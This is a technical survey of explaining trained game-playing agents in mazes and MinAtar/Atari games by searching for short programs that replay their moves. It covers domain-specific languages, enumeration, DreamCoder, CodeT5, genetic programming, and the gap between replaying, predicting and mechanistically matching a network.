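# Explaining Game-Playing Agents with Small Programs: Methods in Atari and Maze Environments, and Their Limits

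## Trained agents, small games, and what it means for a program to explain an agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, receives scores for how well it is doing, and changes over many attempts to score higher. In most current work, the part that changes is a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers called weights. A network can play very well without anyone, including its designers, being able to tell from its weights why it makes a particular move. One alternative is to search for a short computer program that makes the same moves, and then read the program. Researchers have tried this mainly on mazes and simplified arcade games, which are small enough that the search might succeed. How much a reader learns about the network this way depends on what "this program explains the agent"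 means, and it can mean at least three things.

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and produces a reward, a single number that in many games is zero most of the time. A policy is the rule that the agent uses to choose actions from observations. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions so far, which matters for agents with a memory; simpler agents use only the latest observation. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions in one episode of play, and a sub-trajectory is a short consecutive piece of it. The return is the total reward in an episode. Training usually aims to maximize a discounted version, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Two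 policies can earn the same return with different moves, so a program that plays as well as an agent may not choose the same actions.

### The maze and the arcade games

The simplest case is the maze runner in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023), an agent that has to find the exit of a grid maze without ever receiving the whole map. It receives the compass direction it is facing and a 5 by 5 patch of cells, each of which is a wall, empty or the goal. It can move forward one cell, or turn left or right in place. The patch turns with the agent, so the cell directly ahead is always at coordinates (2,1) in the patch.

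They trained this agent with the default settings from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), whose method keeps editing the practice mazes so that they stay just beyond what the agent can do. In that work, an agent that reached the exit after T steps earned 1 − T/250, one that ran out of time earned nothing, and training took roughly 350 million steps. The network also had a memory that carried information from one step to the next, so its move could depend on a cell no longer in view. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), which needed one agent of this kind, compared four that differed only in their random training seed and kept the best, because individual agents varied so much. An explanation therefore applies to one trained network and may not hold for others trained the same way.

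Full Atari games have a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and up to 18 actions, and a single frame often does not show which way things are moving. Pong (a tennis game with two paddles) and Breakout (one paddle, a ball and a wall of bricks) are common tests for program explanations. *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) reduces five Atari games to a 10 by 10 grid. It replaces colours with a separate layer of zeros and ones for each kind of object, and extra layers show direction of travel. The six actions are moving in four directions, firing, and doing nothing.

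In the MinAtar version of Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom row and shoots upward at a block of aliens. The aliens move sideways together, and when one of them reaches the edge, they all drop a row and reverse. The player scores one point for each alien hit. The aliens shoot back, and the game ends when an alien or a bullet touches the cannon. In Asterix, the player moves freely while enemies and treasure cross the screen horizontally. Treasure is worth one point, and contact with an enemy ends the game. Both games speed up as they go on, and both deliberately add a little noise. With probability 0.1, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen. A trajectory used to explain the agent therefore has to record the chosen action, because the movement on the screen may not reflect it.

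### Why not read the network itself?

A network turns left because its output for "left" is higher than its outputs for the other actions. We can inspect all the arithmetic that produces that output, but almost none of it is informative. Young and Tian's network for the MinAtar games is tiny by current standards, with one layer of sixteen 3 by 3 filters followed by one layer of 128 units. A 3 by 3 filter fits on a 10 by 10 grid in 64 positions, so the sixteen filters produce 1,024 numbers. Connecting each of these to each of the 128 units takes 131,072 weights.

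Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to describe the difficulty: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. Researchers know a neural network's implementation completely. But "Why did it turn left?" is a question about the algorithm, and a person cannot read the answer from the weights. Looking at units one at a time does not help much either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human. Their evidence comes mostly from language models, but training does not reward a game agent for keeping separate units for walls and aliens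 either.

A program can explain an agent's action by stating the condition that leads to it. In *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024) found pieces of code for the maze runner that combine into a rule to turn left if the cell directly ahead is a wall and go forward otherwise. A reader can check the condition against the maze, change the cell, and work out what the program would do instead. The explanation is limited to what the program's small, purpose-built language can express, and it is useful only if the program stands in the right relation to the network.

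That relation is not an issue for everyone who writes policies as programs. Some researchers train a policy that is itself a program, with no network behind it when it plays. Reading the program is then reading the policy, and the open questions are whether it plays well and whether it is short enough to follow. Others start with a trained network and fit a program to it. The network still makes the decisions, and the program can describe the network incorrectly even if it is easy to read.

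Verma and colleagues named the approach in 2018. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) had already used automatic search to find readable policies, evolving them as compact equations in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*. Verma and colleagues wanted a program that drives a simulated racing car. The space of possible programs is vast, and a small edit to a program can change its reward erratically, so they first trained a network to drive and then searched for a program whose outputs were as close as possible to the network's. They called the network an oracle; this report calls it the teacher. The program they found for the accelerator uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It can complete a lap, though it performs less well than the network. They used imitation as a means of getting a program that drove well and that people could read and check. The programs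 drove more smoothly than their teachers, which suited that aim but makes them less faithful as explanations of the networks.

Few methods for explaining trained agents use programs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain. It counts 176 explanations of a whole policy, 90 of a single action, and only 13 of a particular sequence of moves. The best-known method for single actions is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affected the choice. Whole policies can be summarised with clips of important moments or put into a readable form. Of the 88 works that put policies into a readable form, 27 use decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, and eight use programs, three of them learned directly and five fitted to a trained network. The survey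 also gives a reason for caution about the whole field, since only 55 of the 238 papers squarely within it compare their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 test them on users. It is still largely an assumption that people understand an agent better once they have a program.

### Three claims

An agent in a corridor one cell wide walks north two cells, meets a wall, turns left into the only opening, and walks on. Its recorded moves are forward, forward, left, forward. The program quoted above, which turns left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves forward, makes the same four moves. The question is what we can learn about the agent from this match.

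A program that explains an agent must at least repeat the agent's recorded actions, which I call the replay claim. Formally, a program ρ replays a sub-trajectory if ρ(s) = a for every recorded pair of an observation s and an action a. Eberhardinger and colleagues use this test in both of their papers. A single wrong move means failure, but a short recording can let the wrong program pass. If the recording ended after the third move, a rival program would pass too: if the cell on the left is open, turn left; otherwise go forward. The rival gives a different reason for the same turn. Only the fourth move rules it out, because after the turn the cell on the agent's left is the one it has just come from, which is open, so the rival would turn left again. In 2024, Eberhardinger and colleagues warn of such a "false explanation", which points to cells that played no part in the decision, and they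 think it much more likely for short programs. Their 2023 paper also concedes that explanations fitted to pieces of an episode can be wrong.

The prediction claim is the stronger claim that the program also picks the agent's action in states outside the recording. Suppose the agent enters a new corridor that bends to the right and turns right there, as a competent maze runner would. The program, which repeated the old recording without a mistake, meets the wall and turns left. It then faces another wall, turns left again, and walks back the way it came to the start. So a program can replay a recording correctly and still fail to predict the agent's actions elsewhere, and the original four moves would not have revealed the failure.

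A replay test on fresh recordings is still not a prediction test if the program is chosen after the moves are known. This happens in the 2023 paper, which counts a new sub-trajectory as solved if any one of the programs found so far repeats it. A prediction test has to fix the program first and specify which states it covers, because agreement on one kind of state may not extend to another. The clearest evidence for this comes from outside games. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match brackets and then simplified part of their internal workings. On bracket patterns like those in training, a drastically simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the simplified version's predictions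 diverged. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, which does not make it a more accurate description of the original. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) draws the general lesson that explanations checked only on the kind of data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It proposes testing them under controlled changes that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the shortcuts that compete with it.

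A program can predict an agent's actions perfectly without computing them the way the network does. The mechanism claim is that the program's steps correspond to steps in the network's own computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

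Suppose every maze is a single winding corridor with no junctions or dead ends, and the agent starts facing along it. A better program is then to go forward if the way ahead is open, and otherwise to turn left if the left cell is open and right if it is not. Suppose also that the network never uses the left cell. When it meets a wall, it turns left if the right cell is a wall and right if it is not. Exactly one side is open at every bend, so the two rules always agree. The program predicts every move but gives the wrong reason for the turns, because it uses the left cell and the network uses the right one. Editing an observation at a bend so that both sides are open would reveal the difference, since the program would turn left and the network would turn right.

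Testing on more mazes cannot always distinguish two systems. Suppose the observation is only three cells (ahead, left and right), each either wall or open, which gives eight possible observations. One system runs the program's two tests in order, checking the cell ahead and then deciding whether to look to the side. Another stores an action for each of the eight patterns and looks up the match. They choose the same action for every possible input, so no experiment with mazes, real or edited, could tell them apart, even though only the first runs the tests. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for every kind of readable stand-in, noting that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms and that a stand-in may contain mechanisms the original lacks.

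For some purposes, such as knowing what a maze runner will do in a fixed set of mazes, the prediction claim seems to be enough. It is not enough for someone who wants to alter the network or rely on it in untested conditions, because what happens then depends on the computation the network actually performs. Evidence for the mechanism claim therefore has to come at least partly from inside the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats whether two models run the same high-level algorithm as a research question in its own right, and approaches it by comparing their internal representations.

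## Choosing what the program can see and what it can say

Before searching for a program, researchers have to choose what information about the game it receives and which tests and actions it can contain. These choices limit the explanations that the search can produce, whatever the network is doing. Researchers often write a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with only the actions, objects and tests that one kind of environment needs.

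### A language for the maze runner

The DSL of Eberhardinger and colleagues borrows its form from Lisp, an old programming language in which every expression is a bracketed list with the function first, so that `(and a b)` means "a and b". The functions and constants that a DSL supplies from the start are its primitives. In the 2024 paper, programs for the maze runner can use these:

| Primitive | Takes | Returns |
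|---|---|---|
| left, right, forward | nothing | an action |
| wall, empty, goal | nothing | an object |
| 0 to 5 | nothing | an integer |
| direction-0 to direction-3 | nothing | a compass direction |
| get | the map and two integers | the cell at those coordinates |
| get-game-obj | a cell | the object in that cell |
| eq-obj? | a cell and an object | true or false |
| eq-direction? | the agent's direction and a compass direction | true or false |
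| and, or | two true-or-false values | true or false |
| not | one true-or-false value | true or false |
| if | a true-or-false value and two alternatives | one of the alternatives |

The second and third columns give each primitive's type. Types rule out meaningless comparisons, such as a wall with a left turn, and can also rule out tests that are meaningful but useless. In an earlier version of the language, described in *Towards Explainable Decision Making with Neural Program Synthesis and Library Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023), `eq-obj?` accepted any two objects, so a program could test whether a wall is a wall. The later version gives cells their own type and requires one in every comparison. According to the 2024 paper, such restrictions make programs shorter. Some useless tests remain possible, because a program can still use `get-game-obj` to compare a cell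 with itself.

For Space Invaders and Asterix, Eberhardinger and colleagues add functions that return an object's x or y coordinate, and functions that test whether two coordinates are equal or one is greater. The x and y coordinates have different types, so programs cannot compare an x with a y. These tests are informative only for objects that move, since a program that fetches a cell with `get` already contains the cell's coordinates.

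The 2024 paper's example program is a single `if`, written here with the inputs of `eq-obj?` in the order that the table requires:

```
(if (eq-obj? (get x 1 0) goal-obj) left-action forward-action)
```

The letter x stands for the agent's 5 by 5 patch of maze. To run the program we need some observations, and the 2023 papers print a sequence of five, each with the move that followed. Here A is the agent, which always faces right, # is a wall and a dot is an empty cell:

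```
1. left    2. left    3. left    4. forward 5. forward
#####      .####      ...#.      #####      #####
#####      #####      .#.##      #####      #####
A####      A####      A#...      A....      A....
.####      #####      #####      ##.##      #.###
.####      #####      #####      ...#.      ..#..
```

Row and column numbers start at 0, so the agent is at (2,0). The cell ahead of it is (2,1), and the cell to its left is (1,0). On the first observation, `get` returns the cell at (1,0), which is a wall. The comparison with the goal is false, so `if` returns the second alternative, forward. The recorded move is left, so the example program fails at the first step of this sequence.

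The rule from the previous section, which turns left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise goes forward, reproduces all five moves. It does not explain why the agent, which begins in a dead end whose only exit is on its right, turns left three times when one right turn would have been enough.

### Counting the programs

The simplest programs that use the maze as input test one cell for one object and choose between two actions based on the result. With 25 cells, 3 objects and 9 ordered pairs of actions, there are 675 such programs. In 225 of them the two actions are the same, so the test makes no difference.

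Six of the 675 programs reproduce the five moves above. Two of them test the cell ahead, one for a wall and the other for an empty space. The other four apply the same tests to (4,1) or (4,4), two cells in the bottom row of the patch. Both happen to be walls in the first three observations and empty in the last two, although neither affects whether the agent can move forward. All six are equally short and accurate on this recording, but four of them base the move on the wrong part of the maze. A test of the compass direction would also fit, because the agent faces the same way in the last two observations and other ways in the first three.

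Joining two cell tests with "and" or "or" gives 75 × 75 × 2 × 9 = 101,250 programs, about half of them duplicates because the order of the tests does not matter. A computer can try all of these on a short recording. But each further test multiplies the count by 150, so there are about 342 billion programs with a chain of five tests, even without "not", comparisons between cells or one `if` inside another. The arcade games allow even more programs. If a game has 100 cells, six actions and four kinds of object, there are 14,400 programs with one test and 11.5 million with two.

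Eberhardinger and colleagues generate programs from a uniform probabilistic grammar. Generation starts from the type that the program has to return, picks at random a primitive that returns it, and does the same for each of that primitive's inputs until there is nothing left to fill in. Every primitive that fits has the same chance. This does not make every program equally likely. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that `if` can return only actions and that coordinates run from 0 to 4. An action then has four possible sources, a true-or-false value has five, and an object has four. The rule that tests for a wall ahead has a probability of

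1/4 (`if`) × 1/5 (`eq-obj?`) × 1/25 (the coordinates) × 1/4 (wall) × 1/16 (the two actions) = 1/32,000.

A particular program with two tests joined by "and" has a probability of 1 in 80 million. The grammar therefore heavily favours short programs even before any data is considered. A short program found by such a search partly reflects that preference, so it is weak evidence that the network's own rule is simple.

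### Pixels, memory, object lists and grids

The maze language takes a small grid of symbols as input, which few games provide. Atari games provide other kinds of input, but each loses some information or makes some things hard to express.

A program that receives the raw pixels has access to everything on the screen. But an Atari frame has 33,600 pixels, and a test of one pixel means little to a reader, so these programs need functions that summarise the image. *From Code to Play* (Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier Atari programs, evolved by Wilson and colleagues, that process the pixels with ready-made mathematical, statistical and list functions. The reader then has to work out how a statistic of the screen relates to an object in the game, such as the ball.

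The Atari console has only 128 bytes of memory, which researchers can read directly while a game runs. These bytes hold object positions, timers and scores. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) point out that some games pack an object's type, orientation and offset into a single byte. In Kangaroo, the player's position depends on several bytes, and the game stores height as a category. A program that tests whether a byte is greater than 40 could predict an agent's moves very well and still explain nothing to someone who does not know how the game's programmers used that byte.

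*OCAtari* produces a list of the objects in a game, each with a category, position, size and colour. It finds them either by their colours on the screen or by decoding the game's memory, which is about 50 times faster. On seven games, Delfosse and colleagues measured an average detection score of 94% for the memory method, against 77% and 32% for two neural networks that had learned to find objects from the image. The score penalises both missed objects and false detections, and 100% is perfect. Agents that received only the objects' positions in the last two frames played eight games at least as well as agents trained on pixels, so for those games the lists seem to contain enough to play well. Using two frames also shows how objects move, which a single list would not.

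The lists leave out fixed scenery. This matters little in Pong, where the walls never change and an agent can learn where they are. In Ms. Pac-Man, the missing scenery includes the maze, so a program that uses only the list could not have a rule such as "turn left if there is a wall ahead". The memory method can also add information. It keeps track of ghosts while they blink off the screen, so a program could refer to a ghost that is missing from the frame the network received.

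MinAtar needs no such extraction, because it already has a layer for each kind of object. Eberhardinger and colleagues converted these layers into one 10 by 10 grid for their programs. Their 2023 paper does not give the rule for cells where several layers are active. The rule matters in Space Invaders, where Young and Tian give every alien's cell at least two active layers, one for the alien and one for its direction, left or right. The single grid keeps the direction only if it has separate symbols for aliens moving left and aliens moving right. Asterix is less of a problem, because a trail behind each enemy or treasure shows its direction. The trail can have its own symbol in the single grid, and is lost only where another object covers it.

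### What happens to a feature with no name

If the single grid doesn't show which way the aliens are moving, no program written for it can use their direction, even if the network relies on it constantly. Suppose the aliens occupy the same cells in two equally common states but are moving left in one and right in the other, and the teacher dodges in opposite directions. The program receives the same grid both times and has to choose the same action, so it can match the teacher at most half the time in these states, no matter how long the program is or how good the search is.

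The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any choice of input. If P(z, a) is the share of states in which the program receives z and the teacher chooses action a, then agreement cannot exceed

Σ_z max_a P(z, a),

because the best a program can do is choose the teacher's most common action for each input. In principle, researchers could estimate this ceiling from recordings before they search for any program. In practice most inputs in a large game occur only once in a recording, and the estimate then comes out close to 100% whatever the true value is.

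A replay test may not reveal the problem either, because the aliens often move in the same direction throughout a short recording. A program can then reproduce every move without information about direction.

When the language has no term for a feature the agent relies on, the search will often substitute a correlated one. Imagine a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle, which is usually level with the ball. If the language has a term for the ball but none for the opponent's paddle, the search will probably return a program that follows the ball. That program would look sensible and predict most of the agent's moves, but it would hide the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle, which is what a designer would most want to know about. Delfosse and colleagues cite their own later work as showing that agents can learn misaligned policies even in Pong and that explanations produced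 after training can miss them.

Including the right term in the language does not guarantee that the search will find programs that use it. In the earlier 2023 experiments, the maze language could refer to all 25 cells, but Eberhardinger and colleagues report that two of their search methods seemed to find only programs that tested (0,0), a cell two places to the agent's left. They judged that these programs did not represent the agent's decisions.

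### Ready-made concepts or raw cells

Testing individual cells works well for the maze runner because its patch turns with it, but the Space Invaders grid stays still while the cannon moves along the bottom row. A person would treat "there is an alien directly above the cannon" as a single idea. A program that tests only individual cells would have to go column by column, checking whether the cannon is there and then whether any of the nine cells above contains an alien. That takes 100 cell tests, one for every cell on the grid.

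The alternative is to build such ideas into the language. Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid, has tests such as `frontIsClear` and `leftIsClear`, and loops that repeat an action while a test holds. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, trained a neural network to write Karel programs that earn high rewards. On a random-maze task, its best program earned an average return of 1.0 out of a maximum of 1.1, after the network had tried only 63 different programs. That count slightly understates the work involved, because the network had first trained on 50,000 existing programs. But the language also helps by shrinking the search, since Karel's three tests for a clear path, combined with 9 pairs of actions, give 27 one-test programs instead of 675.

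The same paper's chess vocabulary has even more knowledge built in. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, takes only a few conditions: after the move, the piece attacks one square, it attacks another, and the two squares are different. In the cell-test language, defining "attacks" alone would take a long program covering how every piece moves.

These shorter programs are easier to find and probably easier to read, although Krishnan and colleagues note that researchers have paid much less attention to how well players understand learned strategies than to the algorithms that produce them. The drawback is that the designer chooses the concepts. Finding `leftIsClear` in a Karel program is not evidence that the network has that concept, since the language offers few other ways to describe a turn. Karel also cannot express a rule that depends on a wall two cells ahead, which the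 maze runner's patch shows and its network could use. Using raw cells requires fewer assumptions about the agent, but it also allows many more accidental fits, like the four programs above that test irrelevant cells. Raw cells seem the better starting point for explaining a trained network when the grid is small, because a wrong concept built into the language is harder to notice than a wrong cell. They may not be practical for a full-sized game. Eberhardinger and colleagues propose a compromise in their 2024 paper, which is to learn features that cover several cells and add them to the language as functions.

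### How long a program has to be

With enough nested `if`s, the maze language can express any rule that depends only on the current patch and direction. The worst case is a list with one entry for every possible observation. With three kinds of object in 25 cells and four directions, that is up to 3²⁵ × 4 entries, or about 3.4 trillion. Real mazes produce far fewer patterns, but nothing in the language guarantees that a given network's policy has a short program. (The maze runner's network also has a memory, which these programs lack.)

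*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) limits how long a program needs to be for the easier problem of reaching a target in a known world. The world is flat and divided into polygonal regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. The programs consist of loops of the form "follow these instructions until you reach this edge", and each instruction tells the agent which stretch of edge to aim for next. The paper proves that if the target is reachable from the starting point, some program of this kind takes a shortest route, and its size is at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of regions.

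The proof bounds the program's length by counting edges. A world with n regions has at most n² edges, and the program needs one loop for each edge that the route reaches for the first time. The m-th loop handles at most m edges, each needing at most 12 instructions, so it has at most 12m instructions. Summing 12m over m from 1 to n² gives a bound that grows as n⁴. For the paper's first example, a spiral of five regions, the bound is 3,900 instructions, while the program printed in the paper has one loop and 11 lines.

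The loops let the program take different actions in the same region at different times. In another of the paper's examples, the shortest route crosses the same triangular region twice, first to the right and then to the left, so a rule with one action per region would fail. The program can move left on the second crossing because it has reached a different instruction by then.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The world is two-dimensional, fully known and free of chance, the agent starts from one fixed point, and the "shortest" route is the one with the fewest straight moves, not the least distance. The theorem also assumes that the coordinates of each stretch of edge take constant space, but Shabadi and colleagues show that this space can grow with the length of the route. It doesn't cover the maze runner, which has only a partial view, or MinAtar, which includes chance. More importantly,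 the theorem concerns the best route through a world, and a trained network may take a worse one for complicated reasons. A copy of the network has to reproduce its detours and mistakes, such as three left turns in place of one right turn, so it could be much longer than an optimal program. The theorem also gives no lower bound, and Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs could come close to the shortest route.

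## Searching for a program that repeats the agent's recorded moves

Even the small maze language allows hundreds of billions of programs, and very few of them will match what a trained agent did. Eberhardinger and colleagues compared ways of finding those few in a 2023 workshop paper, a 2023 conference paper, and a 2024 paper on genetic programming. All three papers use the replay test, but the search methods differ in which programs they try and in what order.

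### Cutting episodes into short tasks

For the workshop paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues recorded 14 episodes of the maze runner, each 18 to 145 steps long, and cut them into sub-trajectories of equal length. The first episode has 131 steps, which gives 26 sub-trajectories of five steps with one step left over. All 14 episodes give 229 sub-trajectories, the total expected if they do not overlap.

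Each piece is a separate task. A program for it has no access to the step number or to earlier observations, so it cannot just list the five moves. A program that solves one task may also solve others. Longer pieces are harder, and there are fewer of them. The same 14 episodes would give 32 pieces at 30 steps and 16 at 50 steps.

### Enumeration, with and without a neural network

Enumeration tries programs from most to least probable under the grammar, and stops when it has found five programs for a task or after 720 seconds. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/p programs can have a probability of p or higher, and a program with probability p must be among the first 1/p tried. The rule that turns left at a wall and otherwise goes forward has a probability of 1/32,000, so it is among the first 32,000 candidates. A particular rule with two tests is only guaranteed to be among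 the first 80 million.

The search code comes from DreamCoder, a general system for writing programs. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports that plain enumeration tried up to 400 million programs per problem in 24 hours. At that speed, a search would try about 3.3 million programs in 720 seconds and would need almost five hours to try 80 million. The speed in the maze may be quite different, but rules with several tests are clearly a problem for this method.

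DreamCoder adds a neural network that changes the order. The network takes the recorded observations and moves as input and estimates how likely each primitive is to appear in the solution. The search uses these estimates in place of equal chances. Suppose the network gives a probability of 1/2 to each of `if`, `eq-obj?`, wall and the coordinates 2 and 1, and 1/4 to each of left and forward. The rule for turning at walls then has a probability of

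1/2 (`if`) × 1/2 (`eq-obj?`) × 1/4 (the coordinates) × 1/2 (wall) × 1/16 (the two actions) = 1/512,

so it is among the first 512 candidates instead of the first 32,000. A network with poor estimates has the opposite effect and pushes the right program further back.

DreamCoder trains this network on the programs it has already found and on invented problems. To invent a problem, it draws a random program from the language and runs it, then searches for the simplest program that gives the same result. It also adds recurring pieces of code to the language as new functions, which makes later programs shorter. On a set of text-editing problems, Ellis and colleagues found that these two kinds of learning together raised the share solved within ten minutes from 3.7% to 79.6%.

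### A language model trained on random programs

CodeT5 is a language model for program code. It writes a program directly, one piece of text at a time, without working through a list of candidates. For the maze, Eberhardinger and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs in the maze language and recorded each one running in a randomly chosen maze. They then trained CodeT5 to output each program when given its recording.

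The recording has to be text. Each step becomes a string of 25 digits for the cells, with 1 for empty and 2 for a wall, then a digit for the compass direction, then the move. The first step of the five-step example in the previous section becomes

```
22222222221222212222122220 left
```

After training, the model receives a recording of the teacher in the same format and writes 100 candidate programs, or 500 for the arcade games. A filter runs them and keeps those that reproduce every move. LibT5 combines CodeT5 with DreamCoder's method for extracting functions.

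Long recordings are hard to use with this method because the model can only accept a limited amount of text. A 50-step sequence takes 1,300 digits in a maze and 5,000 in an arcade game.

The training data are probably a bigger weakness. Eberhardinger and colleagues did not remove programs whose `if` always takes the same branch, so the model also trains on conditions that have no effect. Every training example also comes from a random program, which behaves differently from a trained agent in a maze. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019) describes a similar problem with existing models that write programs in the robot language Karel. These models became much less accurate when the test problems covered the possible features more evenly than the original test set did. CodeT5 seems likely to lose accuracy in the same way when it is given the maze agent's moves instead of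 a random program's, although none of the three studies measures this.

Eberhardinger and colleagues (2024) also conclude that 50,000 programs are far too few. They compare their number with the training set in a study by Jin and Rinard, which they say contained a million programs. That study, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), reports 500,000. This is still ten times as many, and for a simpler language with five commands and no `if`.

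Newer methods might cope better with both problems. Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026), in *The Shape of a Program*, treat a recording as a path through space and summarise the path's shape in a fixed-length list of numbers. On Karel and two other languages, this encoding worked better than three standard ones in almost every setting, and its advantage was largest when training data were scarce. But programs had produced all of their recordings, so a matching program always existed, whereas there may be no short program that reproduces a trained network's moves.

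### Genetic programming

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs and produces new ones by altering and recombining the best. In the 2024 paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues start with 1,000 random programs. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks 100 programs at random and takes the fittest, a procedure called tournament selection. With tournaments this large, the winner is in the top 5% of the population more than 99% of the time.

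Crossover swaps a part of one program with a part of another that has the same type. In the rule for turning at walls, it could replace the condition with "the agent is facing north", but not with a coordinate. Mutation picks each part of a program with a probability of one half and replaces it with a random primitive that returns the same type. If the new primitive takes the same types of input as the old one, it keeps the old inputs, so a change from `and` to `or` leaves both tests in place. Otherwise the algorithm generates new inputs at random.

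The fitness of a program depends on how many sequences it reproduces and how long it is:

fitness = 1 / (1 + N − S + 0.025 × size)

Here N is the number of sequences, S is the number that the program reproduces completely, and size is the number of parts in the program. The rule for turning at walls has nine parts: `if`, `eq-obj?`, `get`, the map, the two coordinates, wall, left and forward. If it reproduces 12 of 20 sequences, its fitness is

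1 / (1 + 20 − 12 + 0.025 × 9) = 1 / 9.225 ≈ 0.108.

A program with 29 parts that reproduces the same number of sequences has a fitness of 0.103, so the shorter program scores higher. But the penalty for length is mild. Reproducing one more sequence offsets 40 extra parts, and an additional `if` that tests one cell adds only eight. Adding four of these tests to the shorter program brings it to 41 parts, and if they allow it to reproduce a thirteenth sequence, its fitness rises to 0.111. The algorithm can therefore favor a program that adds four tests to fit a single sequence, which makes the program harder to read for little gain.

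(The paper defines N as the number of observation-action pairs, while S counts whole sequences. This does not affect the search, because a tournament depends only on which program is fitter, and N is the same for all of them.)

Under this formula, a program that gets four of a sequence's five moves right scores no better on that sequence than one that gets none right, so the algorithm has little to guide it towards a program that almost works. It does have a good starting point when the sequences get longer, because it keeps the population that did well on the shorter ones, whereas enumeration starts again from the beginning of its list.

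### Starting with short sequences

All of these methods begin with short sequences and move on to longer ones, a schedule called a curriculum. The reasoning is that a shorter sequence contains less information, so a shorter program can reproduce it, and shorter programs are easier to find. The workshop paper starts with five steps and adds one after every round. The conference paper starts with three and adds one only when the method has solved at least 10% of the sequences. In the 2024 paper, the genetic algorithm moves on to longer sequences after ten generations, or sooner if it has solved 95% of the current ones.

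To test whether the curriculum was necessary, Eberhardinger and colleagues gave each method the 14 complete episodes from the start. Enumeration, DreamCoder, CodeT5 and LibT5 solved none of them. Without any solved tasks, the methods that learn a library had no code from which to extract functions.

The result shows that whole episodes are too hard to start with, but not that lengthening the sequences gradually is important, because the comparison also stopped cutting the episodes into pieces. The gradual increase can hardly matter for CodeT5 without a library, because it does not use its solutions to short sequences when it gets to longer ones, and its training programs are random in either case. Starting directly with pieces of, say, 20 steps would separate the two effects.

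### What the accuracy figures count

The two 2023 papers define accuracy as

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ_{τ ∈ D} f(P, τ),

where D is a set of N sub-trajectories from new runs of the same agent, and P is the set of all programs that the method produced. The function f(P, τ) is 1 if at least one program in P reproduces every move in τ, and 0 if none does. A sequence therefore counts as solved if any one candidate program matches it, even if all the others fail. Ten programs that each reproduce a different one of ten sequences give an accuracy of 100%, although no program works on more than a tenth of them.

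When there are many candidates, one can easily match a short sequence by luck. If each candidate assigned one of the three maze moves at random to each observation, a single candidate would have a 1/27 chance of reproducing a sequence of three moves, but the chance that at least one of 100 candidates would do so is 98%. That chance falls to 34% for five moves and below 0.2% for ten. With six actions and 500 candidates, as in the arcade games, it would be 90% for three moves. Real candidates are not random in this way, but high accuracy on sequences of three to five moves is still very weak evidence that a method has found the agent's rule.

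The measure is strict on long sequences. A program that agreed with the teacher on 95% of observations, with errors spread at random, would reproduce only about one 30-step sequence in five. Eberhardinger and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not ideal, because there are often many good routes to a goal, but they see no better option until they have a program for the complete policy.

Another way to handle many candidate programs is to combine their predictions. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write programs that fit an agent's observed moves on a grid, then weight each program by how well it has fit so far. They measure how often the weighted combination predicts the agent's next move, whereas the accuracy formula above measures only how well a program replays recorded moves. A wrong prediction lowers a program's weight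 without eliminating it, and a program that matches by luck when many others fail counts for little unless it keeps predicting correctly.

### Results of the three studies

In Eberhardinger and colleagues' workshop study, which covered only the maze, LibT5 reproduced the most sequences and the longest, up to 30 steps. CodeT5 without a library had trouble with longer sequences but still outperformed enumeration and DreamCoder by a large margin. DreamCoder did no better than plain enumeration, so its neural network seems not to have helped. Training the network on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 random programs made no difference.

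The conference paper reports a different ranking. In the maze, Eberhardinger and colleagues found that enumeration and DreamCoder reproduced sequences almost twice as long as the language models did. In Asterix, all four methods performed about equally well. In Space Invaders, LibT5 performed worse than the other three, and in both arcade games the library made CodeT5 less accurate. The researchers found LibT5's Space Invaders programs too complicated because the model used library functions even where the original primitives would have been simpler.

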